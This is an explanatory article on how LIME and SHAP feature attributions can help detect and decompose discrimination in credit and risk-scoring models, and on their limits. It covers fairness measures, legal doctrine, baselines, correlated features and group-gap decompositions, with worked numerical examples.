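# Using feature explanations to find and remove discrimination in automated decisions

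## What model explanations are and what counts as discrimination

Banks, courts and hospitals use statistical models to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, commit another offence or develop a disease. These models sometimes give worse results to one racial group than to another, or to women than to men. Explanation methods are meant to show why, by calculating how much each piece of information about a person contributed to the model's output. Researchers and auditors have proposed using these calculations to find and remove discrimination in automated decisions.

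### How a model comes to score people

A model of this kind learns from past cases. A lender, for instance, has records that list each former borrower's features (the model's inputs, such as income, length of credit history and share of available credit in use) and whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A learning algorithm searches for a rule that turns the features into a score that matches the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's (2023) textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes an ideal score that would work like a lookup table, giving the share of good outcomes for every combination of features. No lender has enough data to fill in that table, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so the algorithm has to approximate it. The lender then uses the rule to score new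 applicants and approves everyone above some cut-off.

For a defendant, the features might be age and earlier arrests, and the outcome might be a new arrest. For a patient, the features might be test results, and the outcome a later diagnosis. In both settings, the score usually goes to a human expert, who makes the decision.

Some of these rules are short enough to read, such as a table that assigns points to each answer on a form, but many are not. A random forest, a standard method for this sort of data, averages the answers of hundreds of decision trees, and a neural network passes its inputs through thousands or millions of numerical weights. An engineer can inspect every step and still not see why one applicant scored 62 and another 71, because the effect of each feature depends on the values of the others. Commercial secrecy can make models even harder to understand. Barocas and colleagues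 discuss a widely used American credit score whose developers keep the model private, so outsiders cannot even tell which outcome it was trained to predict.

A post-hoc explanation is computed after training, for a model that people cannot interpret directly. The best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, produce feature attributions, which are numbers for how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

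### Groups, proxies and fairness measures

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which law or ethics forbids discrimination. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it. Proxies can look innocuous. Barocas and colleagues mention that visits to Pinterest correlated slightly with being female. One such clue is nearly useless, but a browsing history with many of them can reveal a person's sex quite accurately. Deleting the protected attribute from the data therefore often changes little, because training can arrive at essentially the same rule if enough proxies remain.

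A disparity is a measured difference between groups in decisions, scores or errors, whatever its cause. Two of the many ways to measure disparity recur throughout this subject. Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in each group, and the demographic parity difference is one group's rate minus the other's. Equal error rates require the model to make each kind of mistake at the same rate in each group. The invented counts below show a lender that meets one standard but not the other.

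| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 70 | 50 |
| Would repay, but refused | 7 (10% of 70) | 5 (10% of 50) |
| Would default | 30 | 50 |
| Would default, but approved | 6 (20% of 30) | 10 (20% of 50) |
| All approvals | 69 (69%) | 55 (55%) |

The error rates match exactly, yet the demographic parity difference is 14 percentage points. The lender approves 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group, so the group with fewer repayers gets fewer approvals. To raise group B's approvals to 69, the lender would have to approve 14 more people. Only 5 of the people it refused would have repaid, so at least 9 of the 14 would default and the error rates would no longer match.

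Barocas and colleagues prove in general that the two standards cannot both hold for a yes-or-no outcome if the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs and the score carries any information about it. They also analyze Federal Reserve data on the credit scores and payment records of 174,047 Americans. When they set the cut-offs so that every racial group had the same approval rate, the rate of mistaken approvals was more than three times as high in the Black group as in the Asian group.

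A third standard, calibration, requires that a score mean the same thing in every group. For example, about 70% of the people with a 70% score should repay, in each group. Calibration was central to the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists led by Julia Angwin found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) showed in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that both sides could be right, because a score can be both calibrated and balanced in its errors only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same underlying rate of the outcome. The theorem applies to human judges as much as to algorithms. The lender in the table has the same problem, since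 91% of its approved applicants in group A would repay, against 82% in group B.

A model that passes one fairness test will usually fail another, so somebody has to choose between the tests on other grounds. None of the tests is safe to apply mechanically. A company can satisfy demographic parity by hiring from two groups at the same rate, even if it chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. A test for equal error rates relies on recorded outcomes, such as arrests or defaults, which may reflect past injustice.

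### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of a protected attribute or of a proxy used for it. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. The disparate impact doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court employment case. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman et al., 2014) stresses that an unequal effect is not illegal in itself, since an employer can defend it as a business necessity. The paper adapts its working test from the US employment regulator's rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. Group B's rate in the table is 55/69 of group A's, just under 80%.

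Machine-learning papers often use "disparate treatment" for any model that takes a protected attribute as an input. The legal concept is narrower. According to *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019), the key question is whether discriminatory intent motivated the decision-maker, and it is unclear whether that question makes sense for the non-human parts of a system. In European law, the counterpart is direct discrimination, which requires no proof of intent, as the survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) notes.

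The two doctrines can also conflict. In the *DeStefano* case, a city abandoned a round of promotions because it feared liability for their unequal racial effect. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have been liable. Anyone who adjusts a model to close a gap between groups has to consider that ruling.

Whether disparate impact counts as discrimination depends on the law. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) explains that the Equal Protection Clause does not cover it, but some civil rights statutes do. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims in employment and housing but has never ruled on them under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation under that act had allowed them since 1977, but in April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge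 of it, reversed this position in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Under the new rule, a neutral criterion violates the act only if it functions as a proxy that someone designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people based on a protected characteristic. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, announced a lawsuit against the rule in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). While the rule stands, an auditor who shows that a feature works as a proxy in a credit model would still have to prove intent to establish a violation of this act.

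### Four jobs that people run together

Suppose someone complains to the lender in the table about its 14-point gap. An auditor can detect the disparity by counting, without an explanation method. This requires the decisions and each applicant's group membership. Calculating error rates also requires repayment records, which is harder in practice because a real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

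Explanations might help locate the cause of a gap in acceptance rates, which fairness measures do not identify. Barocas and colleagues point out that the same gap could come from a decision-maker's spite or from an inequality in society that gives one group an advantage before anyone applies. Feature attributions can narrow down the cause by indicating, for example, that length of credit history accounts for most of the gap, but they do not explain why credit histories differ between the groups.

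Diagnosing the disparity does not determine how to remove it. The lender could drop credit history, find a better measure of reliability or retrain the model under a fairness constraint, and each option would change who gets a loan. It could also skip the diagnosis and set a separate cut-off for each group. This works on any model, however opaque, but a common objection is that it openly uses group membership.

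A person or institution can be held responsible only if they owe a duty and someone else has the power to enforce it. An explanation can serve as evidence in holding them responsible, but it doesn't create the duty or the power. A lender may fix its model without answering to the applicants it refused.

### What researchers have hoped explanations would do

Researchers often switch between these jobs without saying so. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) examined the literature's promises most thoroughly, in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*. They narrowed 1,003 database records, as of September 2022, to 122 articles, then followed citations to reach 175. They sorted the articles' claims about explanations and fairness into seven types. "Formal" fairness here means a mathematical criterion such as demographic parity.

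1. Explanations help to achieve fairness, of no specified kind.
2. They enable people to report on formal fairness.
3. They enable people to analyse the sources of formal unfairness.
4. They enable people to mitigate formal unfairness.
5. They inform human judgement about whether a system is fair.
6. They improve people's perceptions of its fairness.
7. They enable people to put their own, subjective notions of fairness into practice.

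Claims 2, 3 and 4 are about detecting, locating and removing discrimination, respectively. No claim is specifically about responsibility, which comes up mainly under claim 5, where authors expect explanations to help regulators audit a system and applicants contest a decision.

Deck and colleagues find faults in how researchers make these claims. Many claims are vague. Some articles call explanation a precondition of fairness, but an auditor can check approval rates without any explanation. Others treat it as a guarantee, even though a perfectly transparent model can still be unfair. Deck and colleagues ask anyone making such a claim to specify the method, the kind of fairness, how the method leads to that fairness, and who benefits.

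Many claims also lack a moral argument, and articles often treat any reliance on a protected attribute as unfair without saying why. Deck and colleagues respond with the example of standardised tests for college entry. Some families can pay for coaching and repeat attempts, so the same test score may predict different college results for different groups, and a model that takes group membership into account may treat the disadvantaged group better. Feature attributions can't settle whether that is just. Claim 6 also needs a moral argument, because raising people's opinion of a system is good only if the system deserves it.

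The remaining fault, which matters most for auditors, is that researchers promise more than the methods can do. A low attribution for the protected attribute does not prove demographic parity, though some studies treat it as proof. If the lender in the table deletes group membership from its data, that feature's attribution drops to zero, but proxies can leave the 14-point gap unchanged. Conversely, because the two groups repay at different rates, a model that approved them equally might have to use group membership, and an auditor who looked only at the attributions would flag that model as the discriminatory one.

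The survey is better evidence of how researchers argue than of how well the methods perform, because it draws mostly on introductions, discussions and conclusions, where researchers promise the most. Its search also ended in 2022. But the objection about low attributions does not depend on the sample, because it follows from the arithmetic of groups and proxies. It applies to new methods as much as old ones if an auditor reads the result that way.

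## How LIME and SHAP assign credit to features, and when the result can be relied on

LIME and SHAP both feed a model altered versions of a person's record and compare the outputs. They differ in how they alter the record and how they turn the outputs into one number per feature, called an attribution. An auditor needs these details to interpret an attribution of zero or of four points.

### LIME fits a simple model around one case

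*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the model's outputs, so an auditor can apply it to a random forest, a neural network or a vendor's secret formula, as long as the auditor is allowed to run cases through it. LIME explains a single prediction in four steps.

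1. Perturb. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the case. For a text, it deletes random words, and for an image, it greys out random patches. For a loan applicant, it changes some of the entries, so one copy might have a higher income and another a lower income and a shorter credit history.
2. Query. It runs every copy through the model and records the scores.
3. Weight by closeness. Copies that resemble the original count for more. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ is the kernel width, a number that the user sets. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and a copy at twice that distance gets 0.02.
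4. Fit a simple model. LIME looks for the linear formula that comes closest to the recorded scores, in the sense of the smallest weighted sum of squared errors. Because nobody can take in hundreds of coefficients, it first selects a handful of features and drops the rest. The coefficients of the remaining features are the attributions.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted online posts into those about atheism and those about Christianity. The classifier correctly sorted 94% of posts it had not been trained on, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem. Auditors looking for discrimination hope to make similar discoveries.

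The kernel width can change a feature's coefficient a good deal, even for the same model and applicant. Suppose a score rises by two points for each year of credit history up to ten years and then stays flat, and an applicant has nine years. With a narrow kernel, only copies with roughly eight to ten years count, and the coefficient is close to two. With a wide kernel, copies with 15 or 18 years also count, which lowers the coefficient towards one.

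A straight line may also describe the model poorly, even for inputs very close to the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that LIME can measure how well the line fits the altered copies and show the result to the user. An auditor should ask for that measure, because a LIME explanation looks the same whether the line fits well or badly.

### SHAP treats a prediction as a game

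SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is based on cooperative game theory, which studies how players should share what they earn together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players and the difference between a person's score and the average score as the amount to be shared.

To define the game, SHAP gives every possible set of features S a value v(S), which is the score the model would give on average if only those features of the applicant were known. This value is the average score when no features are known and the applicant's actual score when all of them are.

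A hypothetical model scores applicants on two features, income and credit history. The average score is 60, and one applicant scores 78. Knowing only her income would put her at 66, and knowing only her credit history would put her at 64. If income comes first, it adds 6 points (from 60 to 66). If it comes after credit history, it adds 14 (from 64 to 78). Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 10. Credit history adds either 4 or 12, so its Shapley value is 8. The two values sum to 18, the difference between her score and the average.

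With more features there are more orders of joining, and the general formula for the attribution φ of feature i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and vertical bars denote the number of features in a set. The sum (Σ) runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the amount that i adds when it joins S. The first bracket is the weight on that amount, equal to the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The members of S can be ordered in |S|! ways and the features after i in (|F| − |S| − 1)! ways, out of |F|! orders in total. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when i joins first, 1/3 when it joins last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways it can join second.

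Lundberg and Lee justify this rule with a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three requirements. The attributions plus the average score must equal the score being explained. A feature that is missing from the case must get zero. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every set of other features as it did before, its attribution must not fall. The theorem determines how to divide the points once the values v(S) are known, but someone must still choose how to calculate those values.

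The calculation takes a lot of computing time because each extra feature doubles the number of sets, and twenty features make more than a million. Lundberg and Lee's general shortcut, Kernel SHAP, samples some of the sets and fits a linear formula to the results, much as LIME does, but it weights the sets differently. It gives the most weight to sets that contain almost none or almost all of the features, which makes the coefficients come out as Shapley values. LIME's weights were chosen by rule of thumb, so its attributions need not add up to the score. Models built from decision trees are common in lending. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that a variant called TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly for these models.

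### The baseline

A SHAP value measures a difference from some reference data, called the baseline. For example, Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the baseline average.

Suppose a lender's model adds two points for each year of credit history, and an applicant has six years. If the baseline is all applicants, who average nine years, her credit history gets an attribution of −6. If the baseline is refused applicants, who average four years, it gets +4. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether the explanation shows credit history counting for or against her. An applicant with exactly nine years would get zero under the first baseline, even though the model uses credit history for everyone.

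Sarpong and Commey list common baselines, including a record of all zeros, the population average and a sample of the training data. An all-zero record makes little sense for loan applicants, since it describes someone aged zero with no income. The better choice depends on the complaint. Approved applicants are the natural baseline for explaining why another applicant was refused. Auditors who want to attribute a gap between two groups to individual features can use one group as the baseline for the other.

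The make-up of the baseline matters especially for protected attributes. Suppose a model takes five points off every woman's score. If 90% of the people in the baseline are men, the average deduction is half a point, so sex gets an attribution of −4.5 for each woman and +0.5 for each man. If half are men, the attributions are −2.5 and +2.5. In both cases, a woman scores five points lower than an otherwise identical man. But analysts often rank features by the average size of their attributions, ignoring the sign, which gives sex a score of 0.9 in the mostly male population and 2.5 in the balanced one. A penalty on a small minority can therefore rank near the bottom because it affects few people. Averaging the attributions separately for each group avoids this.

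### Filling in absent features

Most models cannot run on an incomplete record. To find the score when only income is known, the software has to fill in the other features, run the model, and average the scores over many fillings. Independent filling (software manuals call it "interventional" or "marginal") draws the missing values from the baseline without regard to the known features. Conditional filling (also called "observational") draws them only from people who resemble the applicant on the known features.

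In a hypothetical town, two postcodes have the same number of applicants. Everyone in one postcode belongs to one racial group and everyone in the other belongs to another, so race and postcode are perfectly correlated. The model uses only postcode, and gives applicants 10 points in one and 2 in the other, for an average of 6. An auditor who has added race to the data wants to know why an applicant from the favoured postcode scores 4 points above the average.

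| What the software knows | Average score, independent filling | Average score, conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| Postcode only | 10 | 10 |
| Race only | 6 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |
| Attribution to postcode | 4 | 2 |
| Attribution to race | 0 | 2 |

The two methods give different results in the third row. Independent filling keeps the applicant's race and draws a postcode at random, so the average score stays at 6. Race adds nothing in either order, and postcode gets all 4 points. With conditional filling, the applicant's race reveals the postcode, so the score rises to 10. Whichever feature joins first adds 4 and the other adds 0, so each gets an average of 2.

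Now suppose the lender replaces this model with one that reads only race and gives real people the same scores as before. Independent filling now gives the reverse result, 4 for race and 0 for postcode. Conditional filling still gives 2 and 2, because it uses only combinations that occur among real people, and both models score those combinations the same way. An auditor can therefore use independent filling to find out which column the model reads, which matters for a claim that a lender used race directly. Conditional filling can show that the score carries information about race, although in this town comparing the two groups' average scores would show that more easily.

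The name SHAP is used for values computed with either conditional averages or independent filling. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages, then proposed simplifying the calculation by assuming that the features are independent. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also traces the conditional definition to them. But according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use independent filling by default. Sarpong and Commey stress that the two methods agree only when the features are independent, so a reported SHAP value is undefined unless the method is named.

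Both choices have problems. Independent filling creates people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The model was not trained on anyone like that, so its output for them is unreliable, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* warns that such outputs can inflate the apparent importance of correlated features. A dishonest developer can also build a model that treats the invented people fairly but discriminates against real ones.

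Conditional filling avoids creating impossible people, but it requires estimating how all the features vary together, which is hard when there are many of them. Errors in that estimate carry over into the attributions. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, existing software for conditional importance gives no margins of error with proven guarantees. The paper develops a method to supply them for a model as a whole. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), which tested Shapley methods with human analysts, conditional filling made the analysts more confident but no more accurate.

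For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend using independent filling by default and discussing conditional values when the correlation between features is structural and meaningful. In a discrimination audit, the auditor is partly investigating how race correlates with the other features, which is a good reason to report both sets of values.

LIME and both kinds of SHAP can also give credit to a "suppressor", a feature that has no statistical association with the outcome but helps the model to correct another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs of this. If the two groups in the coached test-takers example are equally able and coaching adds 50 points, group membership has no association with ability. But an accurate model would use it to subtract the 50 points from the coached group's scores, so it would get a sizeable attribution. An auditor who took that attribution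 as proof that the model rates one group as less able would be wrong, because the model uses group membership to rate the groups equally.

### Whether another model would give the same reasons

A lender can usually choose from several models that are about equally accurate. The postcode example shows that two of them can make the same prediction for every real applicant and still have opposite attributions.

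*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how common such disagreement is. The study trained five kinds of model on each of 24 datasets from medicine, finance, criminal justice and other fields. Four were built from decision trees, and the fifth was logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. The study then compared the models' SHAP values in pairs on the test cases where all five gave the same yes-or-no answer (about 68% of the total), making 93,510 comparisons.

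In 35.4% of the pairs of models, the two feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The study also compared each model's three most important features, the ones an applicant or regulator is most likely to see. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs differed in at least one of the three, and 8.0% had none in common.

The choice of model could decide the outcome of a fairness audit. Thackshanaramana took 200 people from a standard set of census records for whom logistic regression and XGBoost, a popular tree-based model, made the same prediction about income. The top features were consistently education, sex and age for logistic regression, and marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost. An auditor who looked for sex among the top features would flag the logistic regression and pass XGBoost. But marital status and relationship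 can reveal a good deal about sex, so the pass would be weak evidence that XGBoost doesn't discriminate by sex.

The headline figure needs some caution because two models count as disagreeing even if they share two of their top three features, and as agreeing on a prediction if both predict yes, even if one does so with 55% confidence and the other with 95%. The study also used TreeSHAP for the tree models and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression, so part of the difference may come from how each program fills in absent features. When Thackshanaramana repeated the test with LIME on five datasets, tree models still agreed with each other more than with logistic regression, but the gap in average correlation shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. The finding that accurate models often have different explanations looks solid, but the size of the effect is less certain.

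Retraining the same kind of model can also change its explanations. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. The rankings become unstable when features are strongly correlated, like income and the ratio of debt to income in the paper's example of a credit model. The two features carry much of the same information, so chance events in training, such as which records are sampled for a tree, can decide which one the model relies on. In an idealised version of gradient boosting, the technique behind XGBoost, the feature picked first in training gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.8, that is almost three times as much.

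Caraker and colleagues proved that when training can produce equally good models that rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (in the sense of ranking every feature). They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. If two equally good models rank income and the debt ratio in opposite orders, a ranking that is faithful to the model will change when the lender retrains and gets the other one, so a fixed ranking will be wrong about one of the models unless the two features are tied.

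Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP audits for proxies are unreliable when features are correlated, since the verdict can depend on the random seed. This holds for audits of how a lender builds models. It matters less for an audit of one model already in use, because that model does rely on one of the correlated features more than the other, and the auditor can report it, though the finding may not hold after the next retraining. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the order is unclear. The average describes what models of this kind tend to use, but a particular model may have refused an applicant for another reason.

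Explanation methods can also disagree about the same model. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. Much of this disagreement is expected because the methods calculate different things. Before treating a disagreement as a fault, Sarpong and Commey advise checking that both methods explain the same output, define the features in the same way, use the same baseline and filling method, and have drawn enough samples.

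### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even a perfectly computed attribution can be a poor guide to how a fixed model behaves. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for methods that, like SHAP, are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline, and linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. For any reasonably flexible class of models, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

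Suppose a model scores people on income alone, and an applicant scores 10 when the average is 6. By completeness, the attribution of income must be 4. At the applicant's income, the score could be rising, flat or falling as income increases, and the attribution would be 4 in each case. It therefore doesn't show whether earning more would raise the applicant's score. An attribution of zero also doesn't mean that the model ignores a feature. If the applicant's score equalled the average, income would get zero even if the score rose steeply with income at that point.

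Later papers sometimes misstate this result. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey describe it similarly, but SHAP has both properties. The theorem limits what anyone can conclude from a method that has both. Such methods can fail, but they do not fail on every model. In a linear model with independent features, for example, an auditor who knows the applicant's value for a feature and the baseline can recover that feature's weight from its attribution.

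Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then querying the model directly. To learn whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score, an auditor can change the income and run the model again. If the auditor suspects that the model uses applicants' recorded sex, they can switch that entry and see whether the scores change. This method is simpler than SHAP and directly tests what the auditor wants to know, although switching the entry for sex leaves every proxy for it unchanged.

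Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, considered someone who receives an explanation but cannot query the model. Suppose a refused applicant knows only that the lender uses a decision tree. Her score rules out every tree that would have scored her differently, and her SHAP values rule out some more. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if it leaves a less flexible family of trees than the score alone did. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well a family of models can match labels assigned at random.

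By this standard, she learns nothing substantial from SHAP if the tree can be of any size. So many different trees fit both the score and the SHAP values that their decisions about other applicants could be almost anything. SHAP becomes informative if she also knows that the tree is shallow, with only a few questions between the top and the decision. Günther and colleagues find the same pattern for explanations based on a model's slope at one point, a group in which they include LIME. These explanations are uninformative for smooth functions in general, but informative for functions known to have low slopes and little curvature.

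They conclude that current explanations are meaningless unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation holds for similar inputs. This is a fair warning about a letter that gives one applicant a short list of reasons, but it applies less directly to an auditor, who can collect attributions for thousands of people and run further cases through the model. The theorems also cover every possible tree, while a lender's training procedure produces only some of them. If the developer can state the depth of the trees or a limit on how sharply the score can change, the auditor should get that in writing, because it makes the explanation more reliable.

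### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

An explanation method may also work better for some people than for others. If a lender has had few applicants from a minority, the model has had little data to learn a smooth rule from for people like them, and LIME's straight line could describe the model's behaviour there badly. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), lists data imbalance and a mismatch between the explanation method and the model among the sources of such inequality.

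In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested six attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, on five language models. One of their datasets has 1,610 pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words such as "he" and "she", which let them compare explanations for the male and female versions of the same sentence. The model's task is to identify the gender. They used seven measures of explanation quality. For one, they removed the words with the highest attributions and checked how far the model's confidence fell, which should be a lot if the explanation is faithful.

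All six methods could produce statistically significant differences between male and female sentences on all seven measures. The differences persisted when Dhaini and colleagues trained models only on balanced data, so they attributed them more to the explanation methods than to the models. This evidence is of limited use to someone auditing loans, because identifying gender is an artificial task and, with so many pairs, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Another of the datasets, made of COMPAS records turned into short texts, is closer to practice, but its 1,175 women and 4,997 men differ in more than gender, so any differences are harder to attribute to gender alone.

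Dhaini and colleagues mention three earlier studies that compared the quality of explanations across groups. These studies used tabular data, the kind that lenders and courts mostly use, and simple models such as linear regression and small neural networks. One, by Mhasawade and colleagues, examined how small samples, complex models and differences between the training data and later cases affect LIME's accuracy for each group.

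An average fit score can mislead an auditor by hiding poor explanations for a minority group. Suppose LIME's line fits the model with a score of 0.9 out of 1 for the 90% of applicants in the majority and 0.4 for the other 10%. The overall score is 0.85, which looks respectable, but the explanations for the group that may have been wronged are close to useless. An auditor can catch this by calculating the fit separately for each group, which takes little extra work.

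### What to report beside an attribution

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. Most of the items concern choices this section has described. The table adapts the checklist to a discrimination audit and adds checks by group, on other models and by direct query.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The model version and the output explained (a score, a probability or a yes-or-no decision) | The same feature can rank differently for different outputs |
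| How the features are defined and grouped | Splitting one feature into several columns splits its credit |
| Who is in the baseline | A different baseline can reverse the sign |
| Independent or conditional filling, or the perturbation and kernel width for LIME | Credit can move between race and its proxies |
| Number of samples, random seeds and margin of error | Small differences may be noise |
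| How well the explanation fits the model, for each group | A good average can hide a bad fit for a minority |
| Results for retrained models and for other models of similar accuracy | The reasons may belong to one model only |
| What happened when the auditor changed the feature and ran the model again | Attributions do not show the effect of a change |

The checklist also includes a sanity check, in which the auditor randomizes the model's parameters or retrains it on shuffled labels, then recomputes the attributions. If the attributions hardly change, they did not depend on what the model had learned.

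Thackshanaramana compares models using a reliability score. The score is the average correlation between the feature rankings that several models produce for the same person. When four models had a score above 0.7, a fifth agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the score was below 0.5. The cut-offs came from the same data as these agreement rates, so they may work less well on other data. An outside auditor may have access to only one model, and would need the lender's training data to build others.

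For the town with two postcodes, a short report would be enough. It would state that the baseline is all applicants, that race gets 0 points with independent filling and 2 with conditional filling, that changing the recorded race leaves the score at 10, and that the two racial groups have average scores of 10 and 2. Readers could mistake the 0 for evidence that the model does not discriminate if the report left out the group averages, or the 2 for proof that the model uses race directly if it left out the result of changing the recorded race.

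## Dividing a gap between groups among the features

An attribution explains one person's score, but a complaint of discrimination usually concerns a difference between groups. To explain that difference, an auditor can average each feature's attribution within each group and subtract one group's average from the other's. The resulting numbers, one per feature, add up to the gap in average score.

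### From single predictions to a gap

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the following formula, where income is in tens of thousands of dollars and the other two features are in years:

score = 2 × income + 1 × credit history − 3 × career gap

Applicants in group A have an average income of 5, a credit history of 10 years and a career gap of 0.1 years. The averages in group B are 4.5, 8 and 0.5. Group A's average score is therefore 19.7 and group B's is 15.5, a gap of 4.2 points.

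Because the model is linear, each attribution is again the feature's weight times the person's distance from the baseline average. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) notes that with independent filling this holds even if the features are correlated. If the baseline is all applicants and the two groups are the same size, the baseline averages are 4.75, 9 and 0.3.

| Feature | Average attribution in group A | Average attribution in group B | Difference |
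|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Credit history | +1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Career gap | +0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| Total | +2.1 | −2.1 | 4.2 |

Credit history has the smallest weight in the formula but accounts for almost half of the gap between the groups, because their credit histories differ by two years. An auditor who looked only at the weights would have examined career gaps first.

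The sum is exact for any model, not just a linear one. Each applicant's score equals the baseline score plus that applicant's SHAP values. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the same equation holds for a group's average score. Subtracting group B's equation from group A's removes the baseline score, which is the same in both:

average score in A − average score in B = Σ (average φ(i) in A − average φ(i) in B)

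Here φ(i) is the attribution of feature i, and the sum runs over all features. The auditor has to use the same baseline for both groups. LIME's attributions are not guaranteed to satisfy this equation.

The calculation divides a gap in scores, but applicants care about approvals. To divide the approval gap instead, an auditor can treat the decision as the model's output, with 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. A group's average output is then its approval rate.

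### The same division as a game about fairness

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, reach this result by changing what the features play for. They number the groups 0 and 1 and multiply each person's output f(x) by a weight that depends on the group:

g(x) = f(x) × (−1)^a / p(a)

The exponent a is the person's group number, and p(a) is that group's share of the population. If group 1 makes up 20% of applicants, each of its members gets a weight of −5 and everyone else gets 1.25. The average of g over the population is the average output in group 0 minus the average output in group 1.

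Begley and colleagues calculate Shapley values for g as they would for an ordinary score, filling in absent features from the data, and then average the values over everyone. A person's weight doesn't depend on which features are filled in, so it multiplies the person's ordinary attributions. This gives the same result as subtracting one group's average attributions from the other's. The model doesn't have to take the protected attribute as an input, but the auditor needs to know it to set the weights.

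They tried this on Adult, a standard set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Marital status contributed more than any other feature to the model's accuracy and also contributed heavily to the gap between men and women. They then retrained the model with a penalty for any change in output when they switched a person's recorded sex. The contribution of sex fell to zero, but the gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the contributions of marital status and relationship rose.

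*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) proposes treating a negligible SHAP value for the protected attribute as equivalent to demographic parity. The retrained model would pass that test. The full decomposition would expose it, because the contributions must add up to 0.184 however the developer redistributes them. But this protects only the total, which an auditor can get by counting. A developer can still shift credit from one feature to another, as happened in the experiment.

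### When the measure is an error rate

To divide a gap in error rates, Begley and colleagues average the features' contributions only over people with the same actual outcome. Among applicants who would repay, the contributions add up to the difference between the groups' true positive rates, the share of these applicants whom the lender approves. Among those who would default, they add up to the difference in true negative rates, the share whom the lender refuses.

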